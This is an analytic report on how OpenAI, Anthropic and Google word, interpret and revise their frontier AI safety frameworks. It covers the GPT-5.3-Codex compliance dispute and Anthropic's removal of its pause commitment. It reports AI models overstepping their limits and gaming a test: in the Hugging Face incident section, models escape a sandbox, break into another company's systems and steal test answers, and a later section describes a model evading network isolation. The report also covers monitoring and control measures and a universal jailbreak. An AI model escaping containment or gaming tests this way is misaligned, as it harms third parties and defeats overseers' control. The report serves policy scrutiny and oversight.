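No company promises to protect its models against every attacker. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to protect against.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, and it argued that the few employees who could steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, it was worried that the AI itself might sabotage the company's work, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

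The first argument is about probability, and it is weaker if the consequences of theft are much worse. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak or ban the people who use it, but it can't recall stolen weights, which one employee could pass to many other people.

Anthropic recommends stronger protection against insiders at its threshold for automated research. It says developers should protect against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Its own plans for that level include using AI to search records of its development work for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems.

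Google distinguishes between insiders who steal a model and insiders who misuse it. For its weapons, cyberattack and manipulation thresholds, it recommends security against insider threats and well-resourced non-state attackers. It thinks existing background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with employees who misuse the model at work.

Google acknowledges that states might want a model that can help with cyberattacks, but says stronger security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation, partly because defenders could use AI too. It recommends considerably stronger security for models that can fully automate AI research, and says the whole field would have to adopt it.

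OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the broadest. It requires safeguards to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company, as well as a misaligned model. In July 2026, the attackers were OpenAI's own models, which no one had yet classified as Critical.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several models had escaped their isolated test environment while it was testing their ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They took answers to the test from the company's database. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that the models were fixated on solving the test.

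Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability.

A week later, OpenAI added that the prototype was for internal research only and that it had never intended to release the model, which it had since deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI also said it would take the results of its review to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework.

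On one reading, the incident exposed a gap in the framework's scope. Most of OpenAI's High-level safeguards apply at deployment, but these models were being tested. A prototype that OpenAI never planned to release would never reach the review before a public launch. Even the reduced refusals were consistent with how the framework measures capability.

OpenAI gave this reading some support on August 18, when it called for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) went further, reporting that OpenAI "admits its safety rulebook is outdated", though OpenAI hadn't said that. OpenAI was also responding to the possibility that Astra was Critical, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according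 to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The other reading is that existing clauses applied and OpenAI didn't meet them. The framework covers significant internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and the prototype was, in OpenAI's words, "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In explaining its High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI had also warned that models able to act alone for long periods might get past its sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) or its monitoring, and so undermine its control of every other risk. It required any model rated High or Critical to have a report on safeguards against misalignment.

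OpenAI's post about the incident doesn't give enough information to tell whether the company broke these rules. The post gives no rating for the prototype, though High seems likely. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* notes that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model in the same series as Sol, High in cybersecurity. It is less clear whether a test counts as large-scale internal deployment.

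OpenAI also had a safeguard, the isolated environment, and it failed. That doesn't prove OpenAI fell short of its own standard, because the standard is loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the incident, criticized the framework for leaving it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for misalignment safeguards.

The second reading is therefore stronger on the risk than on the stage of development. OpenAI had identified the danger in 2025, but its clearest safeguard applied to large-scale internal deployment. A model can be just as dangerous during a test, especially when testers have made it less likely to refuse requests.

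A few weeks later, the rule for Critical models did apply before release. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. Astra had no outside users yet, so a rule that began at release would have had no effect.

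### What OpenAI changed

In its August 18 post, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and of all tool use by Astra.

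If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also strengthened the barriers separating risky research work from the internet and its other internal systems.

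These barriers failed at least once more, on September 20, when a research model in training got around the network isolation and gained limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

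OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) set out rules for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI said that frontier training should take place without live internet access, and that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

According to IT之家, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure during internal deployment. This access makes isolation less useful, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. Under these rules, a prototype like the one in July would have to pass a review before staff could use it for practical work, even if OpenAI never intended to release it.

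OpenAI is also letting outsiders examine the earlier stages of development. In November, it signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI and cited the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

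Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. For example, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

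### The missing rewrite

OpenAI appears not to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Around November 10, the newest items on OpenAI's *Safety* news page included Control Room and GPT-6 Cyber, but no new framework. CNA reported that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical on the existing scale when it released the model on November 5.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the framework's strictest category, though it did not promise to do so. On September 1, it placed Astra in that category without having updated the framework.

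OpenAI's announcements are the only source on the new version's scope. OpenAI plans to extend the framework to training and to take more account of the environments in which models operate. In its September guidelines, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI adds that requirement to the framework, training will need its own safety argument even when a model is below Critical.

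It is also not yet clear who will have to approve a model's move from one stage to the next. In the November post, OpenAI wrote only that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses safeguards under version 2.

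## What the wording requires and who interprets it

When OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, it allowed a review but did not require one. If it had written "must", no model could have moved to the next stage without the group's review. In February 2026, a dispute over whether OpenAI had broken its framework, and thereby California law, depended on the words "in conjunction with".

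### Four kinds of clause

Most sentences about a company's own conduct fall into one of four groups. A firm duty applies whatever the tests show. A conditional duty applies once something has happened, such as a model reaching a threshold. An aim describes what the company expects, hopes or recommends. A permission leaves the company free to act or not.

The table gives an example of each. The OpenAI column quotes OpenAI's framework, and the other two mostly paraphrase.

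| Kind of clause | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm duty | "every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations" | Assess a new frontier model fully before its first external release | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Conditional duty | Systems that reach High "must have safeguards" before deployment | Review "high-risk" internal use of a model that reaches the threshold for AI research | Publish an analysis within 30 days of identifying a significantly riskier internal model |
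| Aim | "We expect to continuously improve our safeguards over time" | Recommended levels of security for model weights | Recommendations for the whole industry, such as protection against the most privileged insiders |
| Permission | Leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation" | Skip the full assessment for a low-risk release | Leave some internal models out of Risk Reports |

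A permission elsewhere in the document can weaken a firm duty. Google's framework requires it to assess new models but exempts low-risk releases. OpenAI has to test every "covered" model, but its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether a doubtful case is covered.

A single sentence can also mix firm and conditional wording. OpenAI writes that it "will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models", but the sentence begins with "If we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing" and adds "when available and feasible". OpenAI must therefore arrange outside testing only if it has decided that the model needs it, someone is available to do it, and the work is practical, so it could release a model without any outside testing and still comply.

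Readers can easily mistake aims for promises. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Readers who relied on this had reason to be disappointed, but OpenAI broke no commitment.

Headings also affect what the wording requires. In OpenAI's table of thresholds, the entries on safeguards begin with "Require", but the column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". OpenAI also warns that the detailed safeguards in its appendix are illustrations, not a checklist for any launch. The framework requires OpenAI to reduce the risk sufficiently but gives it considerable freedom in how to do so.

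### Clauses that loosen a duty

Some clauses let a company do less when other companies' models are already dangerous. They rest on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. If a rival released a model that anyone could download and that gave novices serious help with a pathogen, OpenAI's refusal to give the same help would prevent less harm, because an attacker could use the rival's model.

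OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards in this situation. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements in that area if it meets three conditions:

- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
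- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

OpenAI presents the last condition as a way to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of its least careful rival, but it doesn't limit how close to that level they can fall. If the rival has no safeguards, even weak ones would be more protective. The risk condition is the stronger limit, though OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

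The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards drive away users and cost money, and may achieve little once the same capability is freely available. One objection is that availability is a matter of degree. A rival's model may be harder to use, cost more or fail at a crucial step, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to overlook these differences.

OpenAI also uses marginal risk in a less visible way. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient for any deployment, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to this judgment. The SAG could therefore find safeguards sufficient partly because rivals have raised the baseline, and OpenAI might not regard that as an adjustment it has to announce. The framework leaves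 unclear how the two provisions relate.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Google's allowance for weaker security around model weights, because OpenAI has to do better than the rival, while Google only has to match other developers.

Clauses that call for judgment can loosen a duty even when no rival is involved. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but the final decision "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Its Safety Advisory Group can decide that a model with high scores is below the threshold because the test was unreliable. The group can also be more cautious than the evidence requires, as it was with GPT-5.3-Codex.

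### An attempt to code the clauses

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts OpenAI's wording more systematically, using affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do and under what conditions. A football, for example, lets people play a match, but only if they know how to play and can find others to play with.

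The researchers analyzed the framework using a scheme in which a document can allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action. Only demands and refusals cannot be bypassed.

They first compared the risks OpenAI evaluates with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which catalogues more than 1,600 risks in 24 categories. By their coding, OpenAI requests some evaluation in three categories, requests some research in three others, and only allows evaluation in the remaining 18. They then coded the powers of OpenAI's leadership, the SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

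One analysis of OpenAI's framework found that it contains no demands. The analysis also concluded that the framework encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows its chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones, especially if other developers do so.

The finding about the chief executive has the best support in the text. OpenAI defines its leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), funds the work and makes the final decision on each release. It can also act without the SAG, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision, but no clause requires it to review every decision.

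The other two findings are weaker. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework can't demand evaluations partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard no voluntary document could demand anything, so the coding can't distinguish a clause that says "must" from one that says "expect". It also mixes the strength of the wording with that of enforcement. A law that obliges a company to follow its framework, as California's now does, makes the same wording more binding.

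The "Medium" finding is based on OpenAI's decision to drop the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. The researchers add that OpenAI had released its o1 model after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks. This shows that OpenAI allows such releases, but calling that encouragement assumes that removing a label makes a release more likely.

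The study is a proof of concept covering one version of one company's framework. It examines what the text allows OpenAI to do. In practice, OpenAI can be more or less careful than the text requires.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the safety report for a model that writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was High but couldn't rule it out.

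OpenAI used three kinds of test: hacking puzzles, attacks on real weaknesses in web applications, and full attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three. It succeeded in 80% of the simulated-network scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

In the introduction, OpenAI said the High rating meant "activating the associated safeguards". The safeguards it then described were mainly against misuse and theft: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, restricting suspicious accounts, checking some users' identities and protecting the weights.

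OpenAI had less protection against the model itself misbehaving inside the company. It monitored internal use of Codex, but only after the fact, and acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

OpenAI then added a note saying it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, one of its Research Categories. It also said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

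The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group argued that the model's High rating alone required the safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said OpenAI had also broken California's law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

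OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance" and that it had found no long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and expert judgment, including that of its Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project said that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

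### Testing the two readings

Five parts of OpenAI's framework bear on the question.

| Part of the framework | Wording or content | Which reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity, column on risks | Models that could bypass OpenAI's controls are a danger "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI's |
| High cybersecurity, column on safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment; no mention of autonomy | Midas Project's |
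| Rules for selecting safeguards | OpenAI identifies how the associated risk could arise in a deployment, then finds safeguards for it | OpenAI's |
| Research Categories, row on long-range autonomy | A misalignment safeguards report for a model at High or Critical in any tracked area, listed as a "Potential response" | Midas Project's, less clearly |
| Appendix on misaligned models | Lack of autonomy is one of five claims that can show the safeguards are sufficient | Midas Project's |

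The best argument for OpenAI's reading is based on the purpose of the safeguards. Each safeguard in the table is supposed to address a risk in the same row. If a model can't act alone for long enough to escape OpenAI's controls, safeguards against its escape would do little good.

But OpenAI put the condition about autonomy only in its description of the risk. In the safeguards column, it limited the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. It evidently could have included a condition about autonomy there too, but didn't.

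The appendix is a bigger problem for OpenAI's reading. A company can meet the misalignment standard by showing that its model lacks autonomous capability, and the suggested evidence is tests for long-range autonomy. This makes sense on the Midas Project's reading, in which a High rating triggers the requirement and OpenAI can satisfy it by proving that the model isn't autonomous enough to be dangerous. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement applies only if the model already has long-range autonomy, so that proof would hardly ever help.

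The row on long-range autonomy is harder to interpret. It could mean that every model rated High needs a misalignment report, or that only those with long-range autonomy do. The heading "Potential response" also makes it unclear whether OpenAI was promising anything.

In April 2025, before anyone had a stake in this model, the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interpreted the clause much as the Midas Project later did, though it qualified its reading with "probably".

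The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the text better, though OpenAI's is a plausible account of what OpenAI meant. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI has to make a case that the model is safe for large-scale internal use, while under OpenAI's own reading it has to do so only if it finds long-range autonomy.

That difference was important because OpenAI couldn't measure long-range autonomy well. It wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for it and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark. The evidence it published pointed in both directions:

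- OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis.
- The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported low rates of covert behaviour, but also stronger sabotage skills than in earlier models. It noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

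An argument that a model lacks autonomy is this kind of safety argument. OpenAI may have been right that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but its evidence would have made a weak safeguards case.

Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* put the episode under the heading "Evading the rules". The word "evading" implies that OpenAI knew what its rule required. The published documents are also consistent with careless drafting that OpenAI noticed only when a model first reached High. Even so, a company that finds its safety rule ambiguous just before a release could choose the more cautious reading.

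The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in a future version of the framework. Its August 2026 post announcing the revision doesn't mention the autonomy wording, which remains in version 2. In practice, the gap has narrowed because OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

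### How the question returned in July

OpenAI's argument about autonomy became harder to make after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity and that the models involved had apparently worked alone for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now".

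If he was right about the autonomy, the models met the condition that OpenAI had said in February was missing. The remaining doubt was whether a test counted as large-scale internal deployment. The incident shows how quickly an exemption can stop applying when it depends on a capability the company can't measure, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, had the same ability.

Critics also asked whether the July models had reached Critical. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

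Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to qualify, but Johnston acknowledged that "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than those the models had used, such as ones that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. One break-in is also poor evidence of what the models could do to "many" systems. The case that they qualify is stronger under the alternative definition, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. It still depends on whether Hugging Face's systems were well defended and whether the strategy was novel, and OpenAI defines neither term.

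OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the Critical threshold, but said it would publish a technical report after its review. In September it designated Astra as Critical, a model Axios distinguishes from the unreleased one in the July breach. When OpenAI explained the decision, it described the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This summary leaves out "all severity levels", the phrase Johnston had found unclear. The summary may only be a simplification, but readers can't tell from it how OpenAI applied the phrase.

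### Who has the last word

Each company interprets its own framework. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the group's final decisions when needed, but leadership can overrule the group. Leadership also decides on amendments after the SAG reviews them, so the people who apply an unclear clause can also change it.

OpenAI's employees can report suspected breaches, and the company promises to investigate them, but it gives outsiders no way to appeal. Courts sometimes resolve an ambiguity in a contract against the party that wrote it, but a voluntary framework has no other party who could bring a case. A law that makes the framework binding can let a public authority bring one.

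Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the company's policy, also interprets it. Google DeepMind relies on internal governance bodies to interpret its framework. At both companies, as at OpenAI, the interpreters work for the company whose conduct is being judged.

Outside reviewers cover only part of this. OpenAI may ask third parties to test a model's capabilities or attack its safeguards, and the SAG "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours, which was useful evidence about the misuse safeguards. But the system card contains no outside opinion on whether the framework also required misalignment safeguards.

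The outside review of Anthropic's compliance checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were safe. Such a reviewer can confirm that a required report exists and that the right people approved it. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, the reviewer would first have to decide whether the report was required, and would need the authority to disagree with the company's interpretation.

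## The commitment to pause and how it was understood

Companies can rewrite their own frameworks as well as interpret them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Some readers thought Anthropic had broken its word, but others, including the man who led the rewrite, replied that the promise had never been as strict as people believed. The older versions of the policy settle part of this dispute.

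### The promise in 2023

Anthropic built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

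Each level had two kinds of requirement. Containment measures, which protected against theft and escape, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Deployment measures, which protected against misuse, had to be ready before anyone used it. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outran its ability to meet these requirements. It used "scaling" to mean making AI systems more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms.

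For example, if a model in training approached ASL-3 while Anthropic's defences against theft were still at ASL-2, Anthropic would have to stop the training run until those defences reached ASL-3. If the misuse filters were the only safeguard missing, Anthropic could finish training the model but not release it.

Anthropic left itself little room to relax these rules in response to competitors. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk when it judged how much risk a model added. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace the one exception to a clause on an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if, for instance, a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it.

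Anthropic also said from the start that the policy would change. It planned to define higher levels later and to make "course corrections" to existing ones. In its announcement, Anthropic called the commitments its "current best guess" and said that changes would need its board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic described the pause more softly in the announcement than in the policy. The announcement said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", and presented this mainly as an incentive, since researchers would have to solve the safety problems to "unlock further scaling".

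### The versions of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, opens with a summary of what the company had promised the year before. Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It kept this sentence in version 2.1 and in version 2.2, the last before the rewrite.

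The rules in version 2.2 made a full stop unlikely. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't put in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. These could include blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It expected to need these stronger steps rarely.

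Anthropic also promised not to train any other model of equal or greater capability until the company met the ASL-3 security standard. If a model in training reached that level of capability, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training". Training could resume once the company met the security standard, even if the protections against misuse weren't finished.

The biggest change was a footnote, included from version 2.0 on, which said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI's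 similar clause has stricter conditions. Anthropic's went well beyond the emergency exception of 2023, because a careless competitor was now enough to trigger it, even one that was not a "clearly bad actor".

### What version 3.0 replaced it with

In version 3.0, Anthropic split the old list of required safeguards into two columns in its main table. One contains the company's own plans, which it expects to achieve regardless of what its competitors do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

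On new biological and chemical weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to send policymakers advice on detecting such threats early. But it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers couldn't cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. On the research organisation RAND's scale, that would probably require Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected to need security of that kind before it could train or deploy a model at its higher weapons threshold.

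Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its safety work. It will grade its progress publicly, but says the goals are not "hard commitments". One goal is to test its own models for weaknesses better than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined.

The company can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models are already dangerous. If it does, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

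### The collective action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

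Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and newer models are usually available by the time such studies end. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND says its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

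Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the later levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

The argument assumes that a pause by Anthropic wouldn't lead others to slow down, and that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have helped to solve it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks however that in the present political climate a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist, and that some companies close behind it would see an opportunity.

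A commenter on Karnofsky's explanation of the new version disputed the other assumption, arguing that a company is cautious only if it acts cautiously. If a cautious developer drops its restrictions to keep up with an incautious one, there may be little reason left to prefer having the first developer at the frontier.

### When competitors' conduct requires a delay

Anthropic kept three duties to delay, in an appendix on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The table follows the wording of version 3.4 and gives an invented example of each duty.

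| Scenario | What Anthropic must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic is a year ahead and can't yet show that its model won't sabotage research. It waits. Four months later a competitor nearly catches up, and the duty ends. |
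| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until its own overall protection is at least as good as theirs | OpenAI and Google both have such models and protect them better than Anthropic protects its own. Anthropic waits until it has caught up. |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay | A competitor introduces a cheap filter that blocks far more requests about weapons. Anthropic works on an equivalent while it continues to release models. |

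The scenarios don't cover the case that most worried Anthropic. If three companies are equally advanced and one is careless, Anthropic has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors have strong safeguards, so neither duty to delay applies. The old policy required a pause by default in that case, although the footnote might have released Anthropic from it.

These duties also depend on information about other companies that Anthropic admits it will often lack, so it will have to use its best judgment about whether a scenario applies. Karnofsky described the appendix as a signal of intentions and thought its benefits and drawbacks were both fairly small.

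In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may also pause in other circumstances. It now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. That wording leaves the decision entirely to the company.

### Karnofsky's account of the original purpose

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, mainly on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay published on the day of the change, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

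By his account, the policies had three goals. The first was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety would be embarrassing. The second was to give lawmakers tested practices that could become rules. The third was to build agreement about which risks were serious and what to do about them. None of these goals required ironclad commitments. A substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal, though he thought a few companies far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat.

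Documents from the time support this. METR's first post on the subject suggested that a company might keep scaling if others were racing ahead, as long as it told its staff, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2023 announcement also presented the pause as an incentive to solve safety problems.

Karnofsky thinks the first goal was partly achieved. The policy led many Anthropic departments to cooperate on filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts the company would have made the filters so hard to defeat without the policy. But he thought the requirements for later levels had begun to do harm. Meeting them might have meant pausing for years, so staff had a reason to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. He wanted people to be able to report a high risk without automatically triggering a shutdown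 he believed would be bad for the company and the world.

He also conceded to the critics that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus before the Sirens, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

### The reply that Anthropic had promised more

One critic replied that this impression had come from Anthropic's own staff. He had complained to them that the company was breaking an earlier, vaguer assurance that it would not advance the frontier of AI. Employees answered more than a dozen times, he wrote, that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He didn't remember any of them saying it depended on other companies adopting similar policies. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose remarks to him had been consistent.

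Another commenter said people had made career decisions based on the promise, and that they had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards over time but not to remove the if-then commitments. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected fundamental changes to such a new kind of policy. He was also surprised that people had given so few specific examples of who had promised what.

The private conversations are hard to check, and the critic was recalling them during an argument. But his account fits Karnofsky's concession, and Williams and Freund also conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

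The disagreement is partly about what counts as a commitment. A defender of the policy pointed out that the old text was clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that whether it could be amended was a separate matter. The critic replied that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes hasn't committed to anything. That standard is too strict, since legislatures can repeal laws, yet people must obey them until they do. But the critic's objection is stronger here because the people who would have had to pause could also propose the amendment, and the company's own board approved it.

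A reader raised this problem well before version 3.0, in a comment below a copy of Anthropic's 2023 announcement. The reader called the company's presentation misleading because Anthropic could always revise the policy to require less, so any pause would last only "until the policy is changed". They also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause until it had sufficient safeguards for very powerful systems.

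### How the press and GovAI described the change

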